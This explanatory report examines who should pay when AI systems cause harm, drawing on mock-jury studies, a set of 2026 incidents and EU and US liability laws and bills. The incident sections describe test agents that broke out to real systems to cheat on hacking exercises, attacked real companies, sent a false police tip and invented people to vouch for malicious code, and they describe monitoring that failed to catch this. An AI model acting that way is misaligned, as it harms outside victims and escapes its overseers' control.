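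They concede that the rule could burden small and medium-sized developers and deployers and slow their innovation, but believe that stronger incentives for safety would justify this. Their experiment didn't test that belief. They don't discuss how the rule could also hurt small users. If the AI company in the data loss case went bankrupt, a restaurant owner with 10% of the fault could owe the shop owner's full damages.

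Joint and several liability also does nothing when blame shifts only to the victim. A more direct remedy would be a law that attributes the AI system's conduct to the company, with a matching jury instruction. One participant attributed the conduct this way without prompting, reasoning that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". It would have been useful to test whether such an instruction stops blame from shifting.

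### How far other experiments agree

Other researchers have also found that people readily blame the machine, but how much depends on what the user asked for. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) described an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, 50 participants rated the system's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, when the user had told the system to hack the accounts, the ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the system.

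The experiments differ on whether blaming an AI system reduces the blame placed on people. When Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer to the story, ratings of the user fell but ratings of the AI system hardly changed. The developer scored about as high as the system or higher, despite being further from the harm. The method may explain part of the difference, because Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party on a separate scale, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' participants assigned percentages that had to add up to 100, as a jury must when it divides fault.

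Ramakrishnan worries that developers will avoid testing so as not to create evidence against themselves. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants judged a developer that had skipped its security tests about as harshly as one that had run them and ignored the results. The user's instructions also differed between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping tests, but it gives no sign that participants would be much more lenient toward a developer that didn't know the risks.

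In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people about 37 scenarios. Participants held both users and developers legally responsible but expected developers to pay higher damages, which is broadly in line with the expert panel's view of responsibility.

Using AI can also lead people to judge a company more harshly. Avery and Schuster (*AI Artists on the Stand*, 2025) showed people identical artworks that a company had obtained from either a human designer or an AI system. Participants were more likely to find that the AI version infringed copyright, and they favoured harsher sanctions. This might offset some of the leakage when the user is a business such as the bank, though copyright cases don't involve dividing fault with a victim.

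Experiments about doctors show that the user's own conduct affects how mock jurors assign blame. In a study described in Medical Brief's *How AI is used affects legal liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% of those told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once found a breach of duty, compared with 53% of those told that the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI system's result.

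*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier American experiments as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable when they reject an AI system's advice. This weakens the economic case for making users liable, which is that liability makes them check the AI's work. A doctor who expects jurors to punish disagreement has a reason to check the advice, but also a reason to follow it even when the check suggests it is wrong.

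### From one victim to thousands

No one had to pay damages because of these participants' decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports on a real verdict from August 2025, in which a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Of the $243 million awarded against Tesla, $200 million was punitive damages, which don't depend on its percentage of fault. The trial judge upheld the verdict, and Tesla has appealed. If the punitive award survives, the jury's opinion of Tesla's conduct will have affected the amount Tesla owes much more than the division of fault did. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure participants' opinions of the company's conduct.

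The participants also judged alone after reading a single paragraph. In a real trial, the AI company's lawyers would emphasize the victim's mistakes, and the victim's lawyers would reply that the machine did what the company built it to do. A juror who wanted to cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% would have to persuade the others. Discussion could correct such adjustments or spread them, and these experiments can't show which. The experiments are also less informative about countries where judges or court-appointed experts decide.

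The choice of victims is a bigger limitation for large-scale harm. Nguyen and colleagues wrote every case so that the victim had made a mistake, because they needed the victim's fault to be close to the thresholds. But the patient who died during the ransomware attack and the applicants rejected by the biased software had made no mistakes. Jurors can hardly shift blame to people like them, and rules that bar careless victims from recovering damages won't affect them. Jurors could still shift blame to the hospital or the employer.

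Past disasters suggest that blame for harm involving AI might fall on the nearest human. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how the operators at Chernobyl took much of the blame, although they were part of a larger system that failed. Researchers call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. One practical reason for blaming the nearest human, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), is that this person is often the easiest to sue.

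Fear of catastrophe may not do much to change how people divide blame. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read articles about the severe dangers of AI. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of how responsible users and AI companies were for particular harms barely changed. Living through a disaster could have a different effect from reading about one.

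A small bias could matter a great deal when the same flaw causes thousands of lawsuits. In the earlier example of a deletion flaw that cost $30 billion, if juries on average shifted five percentage points of fault from the developer to the companies using its model, the developer would save $1.5 billion under proportionate shares and have less reason to fix the flaw. Separate juries would also reach different percentages on nearly identical facts, so where recovery depends on a fault threshold, some claimants would recover and others would get nothing. A class action would avoid this inconsistency but make every claim depend on one jury's leanings.

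## What the AI agent intrusions of 2026 show about responsibility

The mock jurors judged invented cases, but in 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations. The companies that built the agents published detailed accounts of how it happened.

Nearly all of these incidents took place during training or testing. Developers test how well a model can hack by giving it exercises in a computer environment that should be sealed off from the outside world. They usually switch off the filters that block dangerous behaviour to measure the model's full ability.

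### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on very difficult hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that couldn't solve their tasks found a way onto the internet and went looking for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they copied some private data and obtained credentials. Fortune (2026) confirmed that they also got into the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud company. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

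Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They were trying to cheat on the test, and they gained nothing by it, because most of them already had answers that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but the intrusion went ahead.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents overloaded a piece of internal software, and security staff closed some of the gaps the agents had used. The people leading that response didn't realise what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face began within days. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company came forward two days later.

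### Activity on US government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The company found that they had read only public information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

The same day, the research lab Transluce announced that agents had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Its paper, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), also describes a failed attempt on Canada's national archive and aggressive use of many other government sites. The researchers found no case in which agents obtained anything that wasn't already public.

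It isn't certain whose agents these were. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Transluce does "not confidently attribute" the hacking attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resemble those of OpenAI's agents. The school statistics the agents were looking for matched a question in a test that Google had written, but another developer could have been using the test.

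### Anthropic's breaches and a false police tip

OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, the earliest in April, all during exercises built by the contractor Irregular. The instructions to Anthropic's model, Claude, stated that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

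In the most serious case, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, it put malicious software online that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first review had missed.

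In October, Anthropic disclosed some less serious incidents. In one, Claude came across a web page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about someone near the scene. Police systems flagged the tip as spam, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026).

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

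In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for the code. One of the project's maintainers refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The table compares the incidents. The reports by OpenAI and Anthropic describe help for the victims but no payments, so the last row shows who did the work of dealing with each incident.

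| | Hugging Face | Government websites | Four breaches during tests | False police tip | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who built the model** | OpenAI | OpenAI for what it disclosed; uncertain for the rest | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **Who ran it** | OpenAI | OpenAI, with the same uncertainty | Anthropic, in Irregular's test environment | Anthropic | AISI |
| **Which safeguards were off, and by whose choice** | Hacking filters, by OpenAI's choice; the agents got around the limits on internet access | None reported | Hacking filters, by Anthropic's choice; limits on internet access, by mistake | None reported, but the instructions didn't clearly rule out sending forms | Hacking filters and limits on internet access, by AISI's choice |
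| **Who was harmed** | Hugging Face, Modal Labs and holders of accounts on other services | No damage found | Three organisations, and others in the January case | The police, slightly | No harm found, though people had to deal with the agents |
| **Time until disclosure** | 10 days | 100 days for the Education Department | Three to four months for the April case; over seven for the January case | 81 days | 10 days |
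| **Who bore the cost** | Hugging Face, for containment and its own investigation; OpenAI, for its inquiry and technical help | The agencies, for checking their systems | The victims and Anthropic, for repairs | The police | AISI, GitHub (which hosts the project) and the project's maintainers |

### When the developer runs its own model

In the example of the deleted bank records, the developer can blame the bank's instructions and the bank can blame the model. OpenAI couldn't have blamed another company or a criminal for the Hugging Face intrusion, because it had built the model, switched off the filters, set the task and run the test itself. The missed warnings would help Hugging Face prove negligence.

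OpenAI could still try to shift some of the blame. Its agents got online through a flaw in another company's software, and they entered Hugging Face partly through flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Casar (2026), a letter from a US congressman to OpenAI, finds significant security errors by OpenAI and in the third-party software it relied on. Some victims of the Anthropic intrusions had weak passwords or similar security gaps. In a state that bars careless victims from recovering damages, they could get nothing if a jury held those gaps against them.

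The attack on Hugging Face was also easy to attribute only because OpenAI came forward. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events in the attack and still didn't know which model was behind it. The Education Department learned of the attempt on its website from outside researchers, who weren't sure whom to blame. If that attempt had done damage, neither negligence nor strict liability would have helped the department without a defendant to sue. Requiring agents to identify their operator, or developers to keep searchable logs, might help such victims more than changing the standard of liability.

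### When someone else runs the model

AISI's test divided control between two organisations. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, but AISI opened the internet connection and disabled the filters, which developers let it do as a trusted tester. In some runs, AISI's instructions also wrongly implied that the agent couldn't solve the task within the rules.

The argument for holding AISI responsible is that it could have prevented the intrusions by restricting internet access. It already did this in its other tests, so it would struggle to argue that the precaution was unreasonable. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

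The argument for holding Anthropic responsible comes from comparing the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). AISI set up the test the same way for both, so the difference suggests that the model mattered too. In a product liability case, a victim might offer GPT-5.6 Sol as the reasonable alternative design.

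This comparison is weaker than it looks because the numbers are small and the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

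UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, but also that failures in the model's behaviour contributed to the incident. In the economists' terms, both parties should have taken precautions. A US Senate bill would hold both operators and developers liable for hacking by agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

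The test also produced a small example of the "many hands" problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public view. If that had caused damage, a court would have had to consider the responsibility of two developers and AISI.

Contractors complicate the division of responsibility. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also attacked a real website during an exercise by Irregular, again because a fictional target's name matched a real address and the internet connection was open. Problems in one contractor's test environment therefore led models from two leading developers to attack outsiders. The research on monoculture concerns shared models, but a shared supplier can have the same effect. If the supplier is small, victims will want to seek compensation from the developer instead.

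Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It attributed this approach to a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers look for causes without assigning fault, so the statement isn't an offer to pay.

Its explanation of the cause also changed. In July, it considered the first three break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model, partly because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. After further experiments, it concluded by September that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. In a recreation of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

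The first explanation points to the test set-up, which Anthropic shared with Irregular, and the second points to Anthropic's training. A victim who settled in August based on the first report might have accepted too little from Anthropic. Both explanations came from the company with the most to lose from a lawsuit, though Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for its own investigation.

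### Why victims learned so late

Most of the delay came before the developers knew what had happened. The false police tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine more days to tell the police. Anthropic found the first three breaches on 24 July, although the earliest dated from April, and notified the victims three days later. OpenAI discovered its agents' activity eight days after they first broke into Hugging Face's systems and came forward two days after that. In the meantime, victims who hadn't noticed the intrusion had no reason to replace their stolen credentials.

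The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that a US government task force warned developers in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, like those in the EU's Code of Practice, would have shortened only the time between discovery and notification, which was the smaller part of these delays.

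Responsibility depends mostly on how closely a developer watches its agents while they work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test. AISI noticed after three days, through general security monitoring that it hadn't designed for this purpose. Liability could encourage better monitoring if courts treated its absence as carelessness.

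### Small losses and no payments

Hugging Face had already contained the attack and begun its own investigation when OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI (2026) offered technical help and access to its models for defending Hugging Face's systems. In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A company in the AI industry may value a good relationship with OpenAI more than damages, but a hospital that had spent $20 million on repairs would probably want the money.

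The incidents led OpenAI to delay some of its training runs and Anthropic to cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. Such disruptions give developers some reason to be careful even when nobody sues. But these measures only protect against future harm and don't compensate people already harmed.

The losses were also small compared with a systemic disaster. The reports describe copied data, stolen credentials, some deleted records and many hours of staff time. None of this comes near the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, so the incidents didn't test what happens when a developer can't pay, or when thousands of victims compete for the same money.

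They also did not test the relationship between a developer and an ordinary business customer. AISI is the closest equivalent to the bank, since it ran someone else's model and chose the permissions. But it deliberately switched off the filters to see how dangerous the model could be, which few banks would do. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude is not told to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are active.

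### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, one of several public catalogues of harm involving AI, lists the Hugging Face intrusion as incident 1604. The entry lists OpenAI as an alleged developer and deployer of the system, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face as victims. This could help a claimant identify whom to sue.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) explains that Anthropic's breaches count because a malfunction "directly caused" the unauthorised access. That reasoning suits harm from distinct events, such as the intrusions, which belong under two of the thirteen categories, control and security. The same reasoning can also cover discrimination and violations of fundamental rights, once someone notices them.

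Recording incidents in a database works less well for diffuse harms. A database can record one faked video of a candidate, but not a gradual loss of trust in elections, so diffuse harms will rarely appear there even if they turn out to do the most damage.

The false police tip shows how a diffuse harm can go unrecorded. One false tip in a spam folder hardly matters. But if thousands of agents sent them every week, the police might stop reading tips from the public, and murders might go unsolved. Yet no single tip would be worth reporting as an incident, and nobody could show that a particular one had let a killer escape.

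The number of entries isn't a reliable measure of frequency either. The OECD counts break-ins at three organisations as one incident, and AISI counts 19 actions by several agents as one. A database also contains only what someone has found and disclosed. Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and it later scanned about 481 million transcripts to check for more. Transluce found the activity on government websites by searching public web archives. A developer that has reported no incidents may not have searched for them.

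A company that discovers misbehaviour by its AI agents must still decide whether to treat it as a security incident. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as one, but considered its agents' activity on a wiki to be more of the misbehaviour it had already documented. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misbehaviour of this kind. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that the agents' activity was more extensive than the company had first disclosed, and cited reports that the company restricted independent auditing.

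These cases give little support to Ramakrishnan's fear that liability will discourage developers from looking for dangers, since Anthropic searched for its own failures and told victims about break-ins they had missed. But the losses were small, so the search carried little legal risk. A developer that suspected its model had caused a billion dollars in damage would risk much more by looking.

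## Who pays under laws and bills in Europe and the United States

When AI agents broke into organisations in 2026, no law had been written specifically for the victims' situation. American legislators have since proposed several such laws, and the European Union's new product liability rules start to apply in December 2026. The bills and the EU rules differ on who is liable, which harms are covered, what must be proved and what limits apply to liability.

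### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old law, at least until its developer changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

In Europe, the maker of a defective product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that caused the product's defect. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so European courts won't have to repeat the argument in *Garcia* about tangible goods. A general-purpose model inside another company's product would probably be a component.

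The directive also treats a company that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so the bank that built its own agent could count as one. A business that buys a finished AI system usually isn't liable unless it substantially modifies the system. If the maker is outside the EU, victims can claim from its importer or authorised representative, so they may not have to sue the maker abroad, for example in California.

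The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would cover a volunteer's model, but might not cover one whose weights a large company gives away to attract customers to its paid services. Courts will probably have to decide which releases count as commercial.

Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It also covers financial losses that follow from these harms, such as wages lost during a hospital stay. But according to Recital 24, financial loss alone, discrimination and invasion of privacy don't trigger liability under the directive.

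In the ransomware example, the dead patient's family could therefore bring a claim, but the hospitals and the laboratory could not. The rejected job applicants would have to rely on discrimination law.

Chatbots raise a further difficulty because the directive counts software, but not information, as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed bad health advice. An article had mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. A developer could argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is also information. Victims would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, much as American claimants blame design choices rather than particular words.

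**On what proof.** The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. Courts must also presume some of what the claimant has to prove:

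- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- They presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- They presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the missing element is likely.

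The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The third will probably matter most for large models, but the claimant still needs enough evidence to show likelihood, which may mean paying an expert. The presumption about safety rules could also let victims use the AI Act in private lawsuits. A victim could argue that a developer that never assessed systemic risks broke a mandatory safety rule. The developer would answer that Article 55 of the Act protects society in general and regulates how a company behaves, not how safe a product is.

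Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when they released the product or while they still controlled it. This could be a large exception for models whose behaviour surprises even specialists. The defence is narrower for a developer that can still update its model, because knowledge that emerges during that period also counts. Member states may remove the defence under certain conditions.

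The 1985 law excluded property damage below €500 and let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. The new directive has neither limit. Suppose a faulty AI heating controller causes €400 of damage in each of 100,000 homes. The maker would have owed nothing under the 1985 law but could owe €40 million under the new directive.

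Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and an outsider's contribution to the harm does not reduce what they owe the victim. If the ransomware gang got in through a defect in the hospitals' software, the maker of that software could still owe the patient's family full compensation. The family may have a stronger claim against the software maker than against the developer of the gang's AI model, since the model did what its user asked.

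### Why the EU dropped the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered many of the losses outside the Product Liability Directive. It would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, for any kind of harm that national law recognises, including discrimination.

The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would generally have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

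For example, rejected applicants who proved that an employer had ignored a legal duty to monitor its recruitment software would not have had to explain how better monitoring would have changed a particular score. But the proposal created no new right to compensation, so the laboratory in the ransomware example would still have had no claim in a country that doesn't compensate purely economic loss.

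The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it, and withdrew it later that year. Some members of the European Parliament thought the proposal premature, since the AI Act and the new product rules had barely begun to take effect. Technology companies had also lobbied against it. Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of favouring large technology companies. The announcement came the same week that the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology regulation at a summit in Paris, though the Commission denied acting under American pressure.

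Fault-based claims therefore still depend on 27 sets of national rules. Victims may get help proving their claims in one country but not in another, even when the same model caused the harm in both.

### The Trump administration's reliance on existing law

The Trump administration argues that the United States needs no new liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules, according to Eastland.

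Taken literally, Bessent's sentence describes strict liability, which existing law mostly doesn't impose on AI developers. The administration would have to change the law to get that result.

The administration's view still has some support. Lawfare finds that frontier developers are already considerably exposed to claims over physical harm. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as flexible enough for new situations. He added that the Federal Trade Commission could use its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. But his testimony supports the administration only in part, because he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

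Other experts doubt that current law is enough. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they ask models to do. Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody legally liable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he argues for changing the law.

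Weil's warning is most convincing where the developer was careful or the loss is purely economic. If a developer carelessly lets an agent disable a hospital's equipment and a patient dies, ordinary negligence law may well be enough to hold the developer liable.

The administration's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that warned developers about delayed notification, also demanded that they "remedy any and all harm" from their models. Eastland reports that the task force threatened only unspecified consequences. A company might pay to avoid angering the government, but victims cannot enforce the demand in court.

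### Liability bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the main AI liability bills, and those still pending will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new legislation on testing, consumer protection and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). To enact it, they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The existing bills are therefore most useful as a guide to what the next Congress may consider.

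Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the **AI LEAD Act** in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators. Much of the liability would depend on fault. Someone claiming defective design, for example, would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

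Under the bill, a deployer would be liable for its own conduct only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But it would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. In the example of the deleted records, suppose the model was defective, the customers had valid claims and the developer went bankrupt. The bank could owe the whole $10 million even if it hadn't modified or misused anything. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth little.

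This would protect victims better than joint and several liability, which usually makes a deployer pay for others only if it was also at fault. It would also give deployers a reason to choose developers that can pay. But a small business could be ruined because its supplier had failed.

The bill would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and it has no overall cap on damages. Its summary refers to harm to businesses but lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as parties who could sue. A hospital chain might therefore need an attorney general to sue on its behalf.

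*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That argument is less persuasive against the parts that impose liability only for carelessness, because existing negligence law already makes developers pay for much of the physical harm they carelessly cause. The stand-in rule for deployers would be a larger change.

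Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar rules in a draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft covers financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury. Claimants also would not have to propose a better design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", which would help them when all the leading models share the same weakness.

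**The Hawley–Murphy bill.** Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy responded more directly to the intrusions with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. Graham describes the bill as already introduced, but Roll Call reported on the same day that Hawley still planned to introduce it.

Hawley said the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes a lower bar for holding developers liable, under which they would only have to have failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness normally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff had seen an agent using the internet without permission, which would help prove recklessness. A developer that had never looked for such behavior could say it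 didn't know about the risk, so a recklessness standard might discourage companies from looking.

The bill would do nothing about the bank's deleted records, because an agent that uses permissions its owner gave it isn't hacking.

**The CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care, which makes it the closest of these federal proposals to strict liability. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The landlord who never received the rent is one such third party, though removing the need to prove carelessness wouldn't by itself make the lost rent recoverable.

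On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

**The RISE Act.** By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill in June 2025 to reduce developers' liability. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025) would give developers immunity when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of how it trained and tested the product, the product's specification, and clear guidance on its known weaknesses. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new weakness. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

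Suppose an AI system outputs a made-up drug dose and the patient is injured. If the doctor should have checked the dose, the doctor pays. If the doctor was careful and the developer qualifies for immunity, nobody pays, even if the developer was careless but not reckless. The required publications might help doctors choose more reliable systems. Based on the economic model by De Chiara and colleagues, this would probably reward better developers. But the publications would do little for a patient who cannot choose which system the doctor uses.

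The immunity was meant to start on 1 December 2025, a date that passed without Congress enacting the bill.

### A model bill for catastrophic harm

The strictest of these texts comes from an advocacy group, and it is a template for state legislatures, not a bill before Congress. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, the category in American law that includes blasting with dynamite. Developers would be strictly liable if their models caused any of these:

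- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injuries or illnesses to at least 500 people, from one event or from one developer's models over twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months.

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Anyone who suffered catastrophic harm could sue, and all the frontier developers that had contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable. The bill sets no cap on damages.

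Adding up harm over a year solves a problem with California's SB 53, which counts only single incidents. But it creates a threshold like the ones in the jury experiment. If a developer's models caused 99 deaths in a year, each family would have to prove carelessness or a defect under ordinary law, but after one more death, none of the 100 families would. Early claimants might not know which rule applied, and the developer would have a strong reason to dispute the hundredth case.

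The infrastructure rule sets no numerical threshold, so it could cover smaller disasters. In the ransomware example, the hospitals could argue that nine days offline was a significant disruption. The developer would reply that the bill covers only infrastructure whose failure would be debilitating for the state or the country. Even if the hospitals won that argument, the bill doesn't specify whether they could recover lost income.

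The bill also leaves a gap on misuse. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives helping to develop a bioweapon as an example of what the bill should cover. But the bill has no rule on crimes by users, so a developer could still argue that a terrorist's actions broke the chain of causation.

For models with publicly released weights, the bill covers only reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. If courts treated this as the only rule for such models, developers who release weights would face a more lenient rule than developers who keep control of their models. That would be strange, since a developer can't withdraw weights it has posted online.

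The institute has also drafted a companion bill, described in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), that would bring frontier models under state product liability law. The table below compares the main laws and bills, leaving out proposals similar to one already listed.

| Text | Who is liable | For which harm | What the claimant must prove | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
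|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Makers of products and components, and sometimes importers | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | Defect, damage and causation, with presumptions | No cap | Applies to products marketed after 9 December |
| **AI LEAD Act** | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Harm from defective AI products | For design claims, lack of reasonable care and causation | No overall cap | Introduced, not passed |
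| **Hawley–Murphy bill** | Developers and users | Hacking by AI agents | Recklessness, or a failure to set reasonable limits | None announced | Announced, not passed |
| **CLAIM Act** | Developers | Harm by AI agents | Harm by the agent, but not carelessness | None announced | Discussion draft |
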